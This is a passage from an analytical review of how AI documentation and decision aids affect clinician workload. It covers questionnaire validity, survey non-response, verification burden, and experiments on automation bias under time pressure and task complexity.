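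Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) handled interruptions differently in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of an AI scribe in 14 US emergency departments. They left out any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. This removes phone calls, but also the two minutes a careful doctor might spend reading a draft without typing or moving the mouse.

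Timing also started only after a first draft existed. For an ordinary note, this left out the time the doctor spent typing or dictating the draft, which is the work the scribe takes over. The same clinicians spent about as long editing the scribe's drafts as their own, with a median difference of 0.17 minutes, but the scribe could still have saved them time on drafting.

Time logs and workload ratings can show different results and both be accurate. In Garcia's study, reading and writing times did not change significantly, but task load ratings, here averaged to a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 61.3 to 47.3. Correcting a draft may feel easier than writing one from scratch, even if it takes as long. The size of the fall is uncertain because the study had no control group and only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys.

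### Disputes about the questionnaires

Averaging ratings makes sense only if equal distances on the scale represent equal differences in workload. NASA-TLX ratings may be only ordinal, in which case a rating of 75 indicates more workload than 50, but the step from 50 to 75 need not equal the step from 25 to 50. Bolton and colleagues dispute the usual averaging for this reason.

Averaging workload ratings can make the more demanding of two aids look less demanding. Suppose a doctor rates one aid 50 for both mental demand and effort, and another 20 for mental demand and 75 for effort. The second aid has the lower average, 47.5 against 50. But if the step from 50 to 75 feels much bigger to her than the step from 20 to 50, the second aid is more demanding.

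Defenders of the questionnaire can reply that this matters less for groups than for individuals. *The Influence of Separate and Combined Exercise and Foreign Language Acquisition* cites a study that concluded that researchers should usually treat one person's ratings as ordinal but can treat the steps as equal when they analyse a population. Reporting each scale separately also helps, because it avoids adding together different things, such as effort and frustration. Gong and colleagues recommend separate reporting because it shows which kind of demand an aid has changed.

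Shortened versions cause more practical trouble. The imaginary doctor's ratings give all of these scores:

| Version | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted NASA-TLX | 925 ÷ 15 | 61.7 out of 100 |
| Unweighted NASA-TLX | 300 ÷ 6 | 50 out of 100 |
| Physician Task Load, added | 70 + 10 + 60 + 65 | 205 out of 400 |
| Physician Task Load, averaged | 205 ÷ 4 | 51.3 out of 100 |
| Mental demand, temporal demand and effort, added | 70 + 60 + 65 | 195 out of 300 |
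| Mental demand, temporal demand and effort, averaged | 195 ÷ 3 | 65 out of 100 |

Reviewers can easily mix up workload scales with different ranges. Gong and colleagues report that documentation tools lowered workload by 14 to 40 points "on the 100-point scale". The 40 appears to come from *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, which found a 39.9-point reduction on a 400-point scale, or about 10 points out of 100. Gong and colleagues take 10 points as the smallest difference that matters, so the corrected effect is roughly equal to that threshold, not four times as large.

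Percentage differences in workload scores need care because they depend on what the difference is divided by. In *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, Hudson, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) report a 60.7% difference between three-item scores of 221.2 without a scribe and 118.2 with one. That figure comes from dividing the difference by the midpoint of the two scores. Dividing by the score without a scribe gives a fall of 46.6%.

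The wording can also change what clinicians are rating. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* asked only about writing notes, for example how mentally demanding clinicians found it. That score could fall while the rest of the working day stays as hard as before. Narrow questions are reasonable when the software does a narrow job, and short questionnaires probably get more answers from busy clinicians, but the scores aren't interchangeable with those from the full version.

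Clinicians also know whether they have the software, so someone who has volunteered to try a scribe may report relief because they expect it. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because the control group knows it doesn't have the software. Comparing two products is fairer, since both groups have something new. To test one feature of an aid, researchers can give everyone the same aid and vary only that feature.

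Workload is arguably partly a feeling, so a clinician who feels less exhausted may in that sense have a lighter workload, whatever the cause. But relief that comes from novelty may not last, and feeling less burdened is weak evidence that she has more attention to spare for the next patient.

Memory is a further source of error. *Workload and influencing factors in non-emergency medical transfers* describes NASA-TLX as a measure for use during a task or directly afterwards, and Hudson's participants answered after each clinic session. By contrast, the hospital staff in *Work demands and physical activity in hospital employees* looked back over seven days and rated their most demanding shift. Such a rating may reflect one bad hour more than the rest of the shift. Asking clinicians to rate every case would avoid this problem, but it would interrupt them and add to the workload being measured.

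### When few clinicians answer

Even a sound questionnaire can give misleading results if the people who answer it don't represent the group being studied. Kashiouris and colleagues invited all 329 clinicians in their emergency departments to complete a three-item NASA-TLX before the scribe was introduced and eight weeks afterward. The average score fell from 72.1 to 31.9 out of 100, but only 25 clinicians answered the first time and 15 the second.

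The survey was anonymous, and the two groups seem to have been mostly different people, so the fall does not show how much any individual's workload changed. All 15 later respondents used the scribe, although only about half of the 329 clinicians did during the study, so the second score leaves out clinicians who had tried it and given up or who never wanted it.

The fall of 40.2 points has a 95% confidence interval from 30.4 to 50.1. This interval accounts for chance differences between small random samples, but not for clinicians choosing whether to answer.

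Selection probably doesn't explain the whole fall if the first 25 respondents were typical. Their scores had a standard deviation of 13.5, so a score of 32 would have been about three standard deviations below average, and very few clinicians would have scored that low before using the scribe. But the first group may not have been typical, because clinicians who were struggling had more reason to answer a survey about workload. The departments introduced a new note template at the same time as the scribe, and the template alone may have made notes easier to write.

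Kashiouris and colleagues call the result suggestive, not definitive, and cite supporting evidence from the logs. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with the scribe and finished their notes earlier. Those figures make some reduction in workload plausible, but we can't tell from them whether it was closer to 40 points or to 5. Clinicians could also have typed less while thinking harder about whether the draft was right.

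Researchers can address survey non-response without a perfect response rate. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, clinicians had to complete the first survey to take part, so all 46 answered it, and 37 of them answered the later one. The national survey that Melnick and colleagues analysed had a response rate of only 17.1%, but its organisers followed up intensively with 476 clinicians who had not answered. About half of them responded, so researchers could check whether non-respondents differed from respondents.

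### Why verification burden has no accepted scale

None of the 21 studies in Gong's review measured verification burden with a validated tool. NASA-TLX cannot isolate it, because it gives one set of ratings for the whole task. If an AI scribe makes writing much easier and adds a smaller amount of difficult checking, the total score falls and does not show the added checking.

A before-and-after comparison doesn't work either, because clinicians have no output to check before they start using the aid. It is also unclear which work counts as checking. A doctor who rereads the laboratory results after seeing an aid's diagnosis may be checking that diagnosis, but she might have reread them anyway.

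*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring the added work. When physicians had AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, they spent 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply. Reply time fell by 5.9%, which could have been due to chance. Typical times were about 26 seconds for reading and 70 for replying, so these changes amount to roughly six seconds added and four saved. Physicians presumably spent the extra time reading the draft, but the log can't show whether they also compared it with the patient's record.

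A time log would also omit part of the workload, because it would record the extra minutes spent on a case but not the doubt a clinician carries into the next one. In *Cognitive Load*, the radiologist Satyam Ghodasara describes how software flagged a scan for a blocked large artery in the brain without showing where the blockage was. He spent five extra minutes looking for a blockage and didn't find one. He moved on to the next case without knowing whether he had missed a stroke or the software had raised a false alarm.

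A useful scale would have to cover how hard it was to check the output, what the clinician had to look up, and whether she was still unsure at the end. It would also need to include the number of outputs she checks in a shift, because an easy check becomes a burden if she has to do it 200 times.

The hardest problem is interpreting a low score for verification burden, which could mean either that the output is easy to verify or that clinicians aren't verifying it. Researchers would therefore need to combine the scale with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs they deliberately place among correct ones, and treat a low score as a good result only if clinicians still catch those errors.

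Researchers could validate such a scale by showing radiologists the same flagged scans twice, weeks apart, once with the suspicious area marked and once without. The score should be higher without the mark, because the flag is harder to check and nothing else has changed. The score should rise much less when the scans are harder to read but the flags are just as easy to check. If it rose equally in both cases, the scale would be measuring general mental workload, which NASA-TLX already does.

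## What AI decision aids do to clinician workload

The review by Gong and colleagues covers 2,885 health professionals in seven countries, but most of its 21 studies are about scribes. Only three tested decision support, and three tested imaging AI. They rated the certainty of the evidence for both groups of studies as very low, the lowest of four grades.

Four of the six studies reported a usable comparison between working with the aid and without it:

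| Aid | Participants | Workload without aid | Workload with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert in a children's emergency department | 40 clinicians and nurses | 43 | 57 |
| Advice on transfusion for severe bleeding | 44 doctors and nurses, in simulation | 64.5 (using paper) | 57.1 |
| PedsGuide, a mobile app for children's doctors | 32 physicians, in simulation | 11.8 (mental demand only) | 6.34 |
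| Detection software for prostate MRI | Radiologists, over 91 readings | No significant change | No significant change |

The sepsis and transfusion ratings are out of 100. The PedsGuide ratings are presumably out of 20, which would make the fall about 27 points out of 100. Gong and colleagues report in their table that PedsGuide roughly halved mental demand, but write in their discussion that it did not lower mental workload. The table is more likely to be right, since it gives the actual scores.

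A grade of "very low" seems harsh for the evidence on two of these tools. Gong and colleagues call all three decision-support studies observational when grading the evidence, but elsewhere they list the transfusion and PedsGuide studies as randomised simulations with a low risk of bias. Each participant worked both with and without the aid, so differences between people can't explain the results. However, the transfusion study found a difference of only 7.4 points, and Gong and colleagues treat 10 as the smallest difference that matters. PedsGuide helps doctors follow a guideline, so it may be closer to the allergy rule than to a learned model.

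### Alerts that create new work

Staff rated their workload 14 points higher after the sepsis alert was introduced. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) appears to describe the same alert. The alert interrupts a nurse on screen, and clinicians then call a "huddle", a short team meeting about the child. About one in 297 emergency visits after the alert's introduction involved sepsis (1,114 of 331,061).

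Sepsis was about ten times rarer here than in the Boston hospitals, so an alert is probably even more likely to be false. The Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) reports on other models that separated children with and without sepsis very well by the usual statistical measure. At thresholds low enough to miss few cases, only one in every 45 to 68 evaluations they triggered was for a child who would develop sepsis. If each evaluation took five minutes, staff would spend roughly four to six hours for each child found.

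Some of those children would have had an evaluation anyway, but the software creates much of this work. The work also interrupts the nurse, who later has to remember where she was. Some hospitals use a quieter first alert that prompts a brief manual check, and call the team together only if the check raises concern. This reduces the number of huddles, but staff still have to do the checks.

The extra work may be worth it, and a hospital that looked only at workload scores could switch off an alert that was helping children. After the hospitals introduced the alert, children with sepsis got their first intravenous fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. The time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 minutes to 102, a change of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, which could have been due to chance. Neither the workload study nor the study of these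 outcomes had a control group, so other changes in the departments may have contributed to both the benefits and the higher workload ratings.

### Prostate MRI in the laboratory and the clinic

Detection software for prostate MRI can appear to save a lot of reading time in an experiment. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 radiologists each read 30 stored cases twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software and once without. The median reading time was 423 seconds without the software and 185 seconds with it.

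Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2023) observed radiologists in a single department for *Prospective effects of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for prostate imaging*. They watched 50 readings in the three months before the software arrived and 41 in the three months after. The average time to complete a case went from 17.0 minutes to 18.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For highly suspicious cases, diagnostic reading time rose from 15.7 minutes to 23.1. Radiologists' ratings of their workload and stress did not change.

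The rise of more than seven minutes comes from a subset of the 91 readings, with different patients before and after, so a few complicated scans could account for much of it. Some of the extra time may also have been useful, if radiologists were looking more closely at scans that needed it. But the study provides no evidence that the software saved time.

In *Radiologists' perspectives on the workflow integration*, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024) interviewed radiologists about the software and identified delays, additional steps and unstable performance as the main barriers. The product was Quantib Prostate, a web-based system, according to Radiology Business. Radiologists who use a web-based tool alongside their usual image viewer may have to open a second window, wait for the result and reconcile it with what they have already seen. A few steps like these could use up all the time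 saved in the experiment with stored cases, which was just under four minutes per case.

Doctors used another prostate aid, ProAI, in 1,978 consecutive examinations in routine practice, and *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* associates it with a 32% reduction in radiology workload. ProAI estimates each patient's risk and supports the routine report, so it may replace more of the existing work. The contrast with Wenderott's results suggests that how a hospital fits the software into the job matters as much as what the software detects.

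A decision aid can also save work after the reading. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, pathologists at three NHS centres needed extra staining for fewer cases when they used AI to examine tissue samples. Each stain avoided saves laboratory work and a further look at the slides. At one centre, the average time to a finished report fell by 30.1 hours when pathologists saw the AI's output during their reading. Most of that was probably waiting time, so the drop helps patients but doesn't show how much work pathologists saved.

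### Help with work that clinicians have to do anyway

Clinicians treating severe bleeding have to decide which blood products to give, with or without software. The transfusion tool did part of that work, while the sepsis alert sent staff to patients they might not otherwise have reassessed. This probably explains some of the difference in the ratings.

*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 131 clinicians in nine NHS talking-therapy services. Some of their patients had referred themselves through Limbic Access, a chatbot that asks about symptoms and sends the clinician a report with risk levels, questionnaire scores and the most likely problems. Clinicians still had to assess these patients, but they rated the assessments as less demanding when they had the report. The difference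 was larger among clinicians who did more assessments each week.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Patients who referred themselves through a chatbot may have been easier to assess than those whose doctors referred them. Clinicians rated both kinds of assessment from memory in one survey, always starting with the chatbot referrals, and could easily see what the researchers were comparing. At least one author is affiliated with Limbic, which sells the chatbot.

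Even if the report made assessments easier, the AI may not be the reason. Clinicians often had only basic details and a few lines of free text for patients who came by other routes, so a fixed online questionnaire might have helped nearly as much. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians symptom scores for every patient but the AI's suggested diagnosis for only half of them.

AI scribes are the clearest case of a tool replacing work clinicians already do, because editing a draft note replaces some of the writing. When Gong and colleagues combined three studies, the odds of burnout with a scribe were 0.47 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). But most of the clinicians were volunteers who adopted the technology early, and the studies had no control groups. The largest study enrolled 1,430 clinicians, but its burnout result comes from only the 265 at one health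 system who completed surveys both before and after. Gong and colleagues also calculated that the odds ratio at a new site would likely be between 0.06 and 3.82, so burnout there could fall sharply or become much more common.

The evidence fits the idea that aids reduce workload when they help with an existing task and increase it when they add one, but the test settings could also explain the difference. Researchers tested the transfusion tool and PedsGuide in simulations, without a crowded waiting room or weeks of false alarms, while the sepsis alert and Wenderott's prostate software were used in real clinical work. Testing the transfusion tool in a busy trauma unit would help show whether its advantage comes from the kind of help it gives or from the calmer conditions of the simulation.

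### How long does an AI-assisted report take?

The largest study of reporting time comes from two hospitals in Beijing. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, examined 185,044 CT reports from before and after each hospital introduced software that detects lung nodules, small spots that are sometimes cancer. Only 78,701 of these were chest scans. The others were scans of other parts of the body, which the software did not read, so they show how drafting times changed for unrelated reasons. The estimated effect of the software is

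$$(\text{chest after} - \text{chest before}) - (\text{other after} - \text{other before}).$$

For the two hospitals together, drafting a chest report took 0.86 minutes longer (confidence interval 0.14 to 1.57). The separate results look very different. These are average times in minutes, adjusted for the radiologists' sex, job title and experience:

| | Chest, before AI | Chest, first year | Chest, second year | Estimated effect of AI |
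|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua Changgung Hospital | 6.09 | 7.18 | No data | +0.90 (not significant) |
| Beijing Anzhen Hospital | 9.22 | 8.46 | 6.63 | −0.70 in the first year, −2.66 in the second |

It is odd that the combined result is a slowdown nearly as large as Changgung's when Anzhen got faster. A likely reason is that the mix of hospitals changed. Anzhen, where chest reports took longer to begin with, supplied 20.6% of the chest reports from before the software and 75% of those from after. Suppose that neither hospital had changed speed at all. The average before would have been

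$$0.206 \times 9.22 + 0.794 \times 6.09 \approx 6.7 \text{ minutes},$$

and the average after would have been

$$0.75 \times 9.22 + 0.25 \times 6.09 \approx 8.4 \text{ minutes}.$$

The software would have appeared to add 1.7 minutes even if it had affected no one. Liu and colleagues adjusted for general differences between the hospitals, but Anzhen was slower only on chest scans, so that adjustment probably did not solve the problem. The separate results are therefore more reliable.

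Liu and colleagues suggest that radiologists lose time while they learn to use the software and gain it back later. That could be true at Changgung, but there are no second-year figures to confirm it, and radiologists at Anzhen were already faster in the first year. They suspect that Anzhen's more experienced radiologists adapted sooner, but they found no significant difference in the software's effect by seniority. Anzhen's second year also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed the kinds of patients who had chest scans.

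The faster drafts at Anzhen may not have reduced the department's total work. The study timed only junior radiologists, and a senior colleague reviews each draft before the hospital releases it. Liu and colleagues also think that growing confidence in the software reduced repeated checking, which saves time without harm if the checks were unnecessary. Their earlier research found that accuracy remained stable after senior review, but senior radiologists may have been correcting more of the drafts.

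### Fewer readings, or easier ones?

Liu and colleagues calculate that the time saved at Anzhen in the second year would give a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day about two extra hours. They suggest that a hospital could use the time for more scans or for complex cases. If it does, patients may benefit, but the radiologist's workload will not fall.

Software can also reduce the number of readings. In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Suppose software rates 900 of 1,000 mammograms as low-risk and sends those to one radiologist, while two still read the other 100. Readings fall from 2,000 to 1,100, or by 45%. The MASAI trial, which tested this kind of arrangement in Sweden, reported about 44% fewer readings than when two radiologists read every mammogram.

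The remaining readings will be harder on average, because the share of high-risk mammograms rises from 10% to 18%. If a radiologist rated mental workload at 30 for a low-risk reading and 60 for a high-risk one, the average rating would rise only from 33 to about 35. If it makes sense to add such ratings together, the total would fall by 41%, almost as much as the number of readings.

This assumes that each kind of reading stays as hard as before, which may not be true. A radiologist who knows that nobody else will read a mammogram may examine it more anxiously, and she may also have to check the software's marks. The average reading in this example would have to become about 70% more demanding to cancel out the saving, which seems unlikely. The case for lower mental workload is weaker in the earlier chest X-ray example, where difficult images replaced the easy ones.

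Researchers could settle this by asking radiologists to rate a random sample of individual readings under both arrangements. They could also ask for a single rating at the end of each session, because fatigue may depend on the order and variety of cases as well as their difficulty.

### Can AI reduce burnout among radiologists?

None of the six studies of decision support or imaging AI in Gong's review measured burnout. Results from scribes, which draft clinicians' notes, are a poor substitute because a radiologist who gets software that marks suspicious areas still has to write the report and must also check the marks.

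A survey comparing exhaustion in radiologists who use AI and those who do not would be weak evidence of whether AI affects it. Departments with too few radiologists have more reason to buy the software, so its users might be more exhausted even if it helped them. The software could also look more helpful than it is, if radiologists who are coping well have more energy to try something new. Adjusting for hours and caseload would help, unless the software had changed the caseload.

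A better approach is to introduce the software to departments in random order and measure burnout repeatedly. Gong and colleagues describe a 24-week trial that did something similar when introducing a scribe to 66 individual practitioners. Scores for exhaustion and detachment fell by 0.44 points, but the practitioners knew when they had the scribe, which could have influenced their scores. A trial of imaging AI would also need to record how many scans each radiologist read and how difficult they were. If burnout stayed the same while caseloads rose by a third, the software might have made each scan easier to read, but the hospital might have offset that benefit by assigning more scans.

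## Whether heavier workload increases automation bias

An AI decision aid that adds to a clinician's workload may also make the clinician worse at catching its mistakes. The argument is that a heavy workload uses up attention, so the clinician checks the aid's advice less and misses more of its errors. Challen and colleagues treat something close to this as established, writing that people are least likely to catch the errors of a generally reliable system when they have several tasks at once and are at the end of a shift.

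AHRQ cites studies that support the first link. They associate cognitive overload with more errors and with "default thinking" in place of analysis. But overloaded people also make more mistakes without software, so extra errors on a busy day don't show that automation bias has grown. Suppose clinicians miss 20% of abnormal scans when working alone and 40% when an aid has failed to flag them. If a heavy workload raises both figures by 10 percentage points, the gap between them is still 20 points. If heavier workload increases automation bias, that gap should widen.

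### One task or several

Human-factors researchers long held that automation bias appeared only when people did several tasks at once. If they were right, this would fit the hypothesis that heavier workload increases the bias, since a pilot who is busy with the radio has less attention left for the instruments.

Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking. They reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care. In all 40, people could have done the task by hand and could check whether the automation was right. Lyell and Coiera rated how complex the checking was in each task. They concluded that the bias is associated with cognitive load, whether or not the load comes from multitasking, and that reducing the load might reduce the bias.

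Rating how complex a task is to check does not measure mental workload. When a diagnosis is hard to verify, people also have less evidence for overruling the aid, so they may follow its errors more often even if they are not overloaded. The tasks in the 40 studies also differed in many other ways.

Experiments that vary complexity within one task avoid some of these problems. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes one by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system for readings outside the normal range. The simpler displays were gauges with marked critical zones. The harder one showed raw numbers, and people had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading. Their monitoring got worse as the task became more complex.

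### The prescribing experiment

The 120 medical students in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* each prescribed for nine invented patients from a list of requested drugs. Each list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The students could open a standard drug reference inside the prescribing software and had no time limit.

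The software gave no alerts for three patients, correct alerts for three, and wrong alerts for the other three, missing the dangerous drug and warning about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check the reference.

Each set of three contained a simple scenario, a simple scenario with an interruption, and a complex scenario. The simple scenarios had three drugs and three other facts, such as an allergy or a test result, while the complex ones had eight drugs and nine other facts. The interruption came while the student was looking at drug information, and she had to find and remember three facts and calculate a dose before continuing.

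| Scenario | Dangerous drug missed, no alerts | Dangerous drug missed, wrong alerts | Increase in missed drugs | Increase in safe drugs rejected, wrong alerts against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 33.3 points | 65.8 points |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 24.5 points | 53.5 points |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 26.7 points | 51.7 points |
| All | 49.1% | 77.8% | 28.7 points | 56.9 points |

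With correct alerts, students missed only 8.3% of the dangerous drugs. Neither interruptions nor complexity significantly affected errors with wrong alerts, and the increases in errors were largest in the simple, uninterrupted scenarios, the opposite of what we would expect if heavier workload increased automation bias. Automation bias does not require overload, since students with three drugs to prescribe and no time limit still missed nearly four in five dangerous drugs when the software failed to warn them.

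The experiment is less informative about whether overload makes the bias worse. The researchers recruited enough students to detect a 25-point difference between wrong alerts and no alerts, but detecting a change in that difference between simple and complex scenarios takes many more people. The increase in missed drugs was about 7 points smaller in complex scenarios than in simple ones, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 23 points smaller to 10 points larger. This interval treats all the answers as independent. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that complexity made the bias moderately worse.

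The complex scenarios may also not have been hard enough, since students without alerts missed about half of the dangerous drugs in both simple and complex scenarios. In a 2014 experiment by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, general practitioners chose drugs for written cases. Harder cases did lower the doctors' unaided accuracy, but did not make them more likely to accept wrong advice.

### What the students checked

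*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) used the software's logs to examine how the same students had checked their prescriptions, excluding the interrupted scenarios.

Students who checked less made more errors, which supports the idea that less checking leads to errors. For example, those who rejected a safe drug after a false alert spent 23.6% of their time on the references, compared with 29.7% for those who didn't make this error. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think less checking very likely caused the errors. But conscientious students may both check more and know more about drugs, which could explain some of the association.

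The logs also show that complexity reduced checking, at least by one measure. Students spent 33.6% of their time on the references in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for simple scenarios and 5 minutes 25 seconds for complex ones. Multiplying these figures gives about 55 seconds of reading for the three drugs in a simple scenario and 63 seconds for the eight in a complex one, so the time per drug fell from about 18 seconds to 8. This estimate is rough because the percentages come from a subset of the scenarios in which students opened a reference, while the times include scenarios in which they did not.

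Yet students were about as likely to open the reference for the dangerous drug in complex scenarios as in simple ones, and they made no more automation errors. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that even the simple scenarios may have been complex enough to produce the full bias, but the experiment did not include a still simpler scenario to test this. Another possible explanation is that students saved time on drugs they already knew to be safe, which would have added few errors.

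In a separate analysis published in 2018, the same researchers measured the students' cognitive load. Their 2019 paper reports that the students found complex scenarios more demanding. But those who missed dangerous drugs had experienced lower load than those who made no errors. Students who were misled by false alerts had experienced about the same load as those who were not.

A person's cognitive load depends on her effort as well as the task's demands, so this may not contradict the hypothesis, although it seems to. A student who assumes a prescription is safe because no alert appeared has less to read and think about. Her low load may therefore result from not checking, and it doesn't show how she would behave with more work. Randomly assigning patients to simple and complex conditions is a better way to test that, and the bias did not grow with complexity.

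The 2018 finding still matters for hospitals that use workload questionnaires to look for risk, because the clinicians who miss an aid's errors may be the ones who report a light workload. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong with eye cases that also suggests this, since clinicians felt less burdened with the AI even when they reached the wrong conclusion.

### Pathologists against the clock

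Rosbach and colleagues put clinicians under time pressure. Of their 28 participants, 15 had more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with the AI. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

The errors came from the AI itself, which the researchers had trained on one of the study's three image collections. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors in both directions on the others. It also showed which cells it had detected and some example images to explain its reasoning.

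| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those negative consultations (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. Negative consultations, in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct initial judgment, made up about 7% of cases with or without the countdown. Because there were so few, the true rates could still differ by about four percentage points in either direction, a large difference relative to 7%.

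Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because the errors in negative consultations were larger with the countdown. They did not test this 8.4-point difference statistically. A rough 95% confidence interval, based on the 19 cases in each group and their wide spread, runs from about −4 to 21, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that the countdown increased reliance on the AI's advice. Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown (p = 0.017). In the regression, the weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. The effect was modest, about the same size as the 0.06 drop in reliance with each step up a four-step scale of professional experience.

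But giving more weight to advice under time pressure can be sensible. The experts' own estimates were less accurate when they had to hurry. If two estimates have independent errors, the best weight to give the advice is

$$w = \frac{e_{\text{own}}^2}{e_{\text{own}}^2 + e_{\text{advice}}^2},$$

where $e$ is the typical size of each estimate's error. Suppose that the AI's typical error was 13.6 points, the same as that of an expert without a countdown. The best weight would then be 0.50 without the countdown. With it, the expert's error rises to 15.3 points and the best weight to 0.56.

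That increase is as large as the one Rosbach and colleagues observed. The match is partly luck, because the example assumes a value for the AI's accuracy, and because the expert's and the AI's estimates came from the same image. But the example shows that a rise of this size need not reflect bias. Hurried estimates may also vary more, which would inflate the reliance measure.

### Why the results differ

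Neither the prescribing experiment nor the pathology experiment found that pressure led people to adopt more wrong answers from the aid. Both did find changes in measures of degree, such as the share of time spent checking or how far an expert moved towards the AI's estimate. These measures can reveal small changes that a count of right and wrong answers would miss.

The students could also spend longer on a complex scenario, and they took about twice as long. The pathologists could not do this with a countdown on the screen. A busy clinician's freedom to slow down is somewhere between the two. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, time pressure in a pathology department comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a timer on each one. A pathologist with a long queue can hurry through the easy cases and slow down for a hard one.

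The experiments also added different kinds of work. Bailey and Scerbo's harder display made each reading more difficult to check because people had to remember the critical values. The complex prescribing scenarios mostly added more to check, and the reference for any one drug was as easy to open as before. An aid whose individual outputs are hard to verify may therefore be a greater risk than one with many outputs that are easy to verify, though none of these experiments compared the two directly.

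The prescribing experiment was the only one in which researchers checked that the harder condition increased mental workload. Rosbach and colleagues did not measure mental workload. Their countdown made the experts' unaided estimates slightly worse, but that could simply be because the experts had less time to look at each image.

Earlier research on time pressure is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rice in which people relied more on automation when time was short and one by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. People need time to take in advice, so a very short deadline might lead them to ignore it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a paper by Heudel that describes automation bias as particularly pronounced under time pressure, but these experiments can't support a claim that strong.

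### A trial that could settle the question

The best test would be a simulation in which researchers vary both the clinicians' workload and the quality of the aid's advice, because a hospital could not deliberately give its doctors wrong advice about real patients. Lyell, Lustig and colleagues, in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, consider simulation useful for evaluating such aids.

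Each clinician would complete one session with a light workload and one with a heavy workload, in random order. In the heavy session, new cases would keep joining the queue and colleagues would page the clinician with questions. Both sessions would include cases with no AI advice, cases with correct advice and a smaller number with wrong advice. Researchers would rotate the cases between conditions so that differences in difficulty did not distort the results.

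They would also need to confirm that the heavy session was more demanding, preferably using workload ratings from the cases without an aid. Ratings on the aided cases could fall just because the clinician had stopped checking. The software would record which test results, images or references she opened.

The main result would be the change in the harm from wrong advice:

$$(\text{errors with wrong advice} - \text{errors with no aid})_{\text{heavy}} - (\text{errors with wrong advice} - \text{errors with no aid})_{\text{light}}.$$

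Such a trial would have to be large. If wrong advice raised the error rate from 30% to 50% in the light session and from 35% to 65% in the heavy one, the harm from wrong advice would grow from 20 percentage points to 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point change, researchers would need about 720 judgments for each of the four combinations of advice and workload, or nearly 2,900, even if the judgments were independent. If each clinician made three judgments per combination, the trial would need about 240 clinicians. The prescribing experiment had 120 students, each with one scenario per combination.

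If the harm grew and clinicians checked less, as measured by the logs, the full hypothesis would be well supported, and hospitals would have a reason to limit caseloads where clinicians rely on an aid. If the harm grew but clinicians opened just as much evidence, they were probably not taking in what they read, and prompting them to open more would be unlikely to help. If clinicians checked less but the harm stayed the same, as with the medical students, the checks they skipped were probably not the ones that catch the aid's errors.

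## Task analysis and human-factors testing before deployment

A trial with nearly 2,900 judgments could show whether heavier workload makes automation bias worse in general, but a hospital about to switch on a particular aid needs to find out where in its own staff's work the aid could cause mistakes or add checking. Human-factors specialists start on paper with task analysis, which breaks work into goals, steps, decisions and the information needed for each decision. Then they watch representative users do the work with the product.

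### Analysing the work on paper

Hierarchical task analysis divides a goal into smaller goals until each is simple enough to examine for errors. At each level the analyst also writes a plan, which sets out when people do each step and in what order. On a ward without a sepsis score, the plan might be "check every patient on each round, and again if anything looks wrong". When the hospital introduces a score, the plan also includes "and whenever an alert appears". If busy nurses come to check patients only when an alert appears, patients whom the software misses get fewer checks. A list of steps would not reveal this change, because the steps are the same and only the plan is different.

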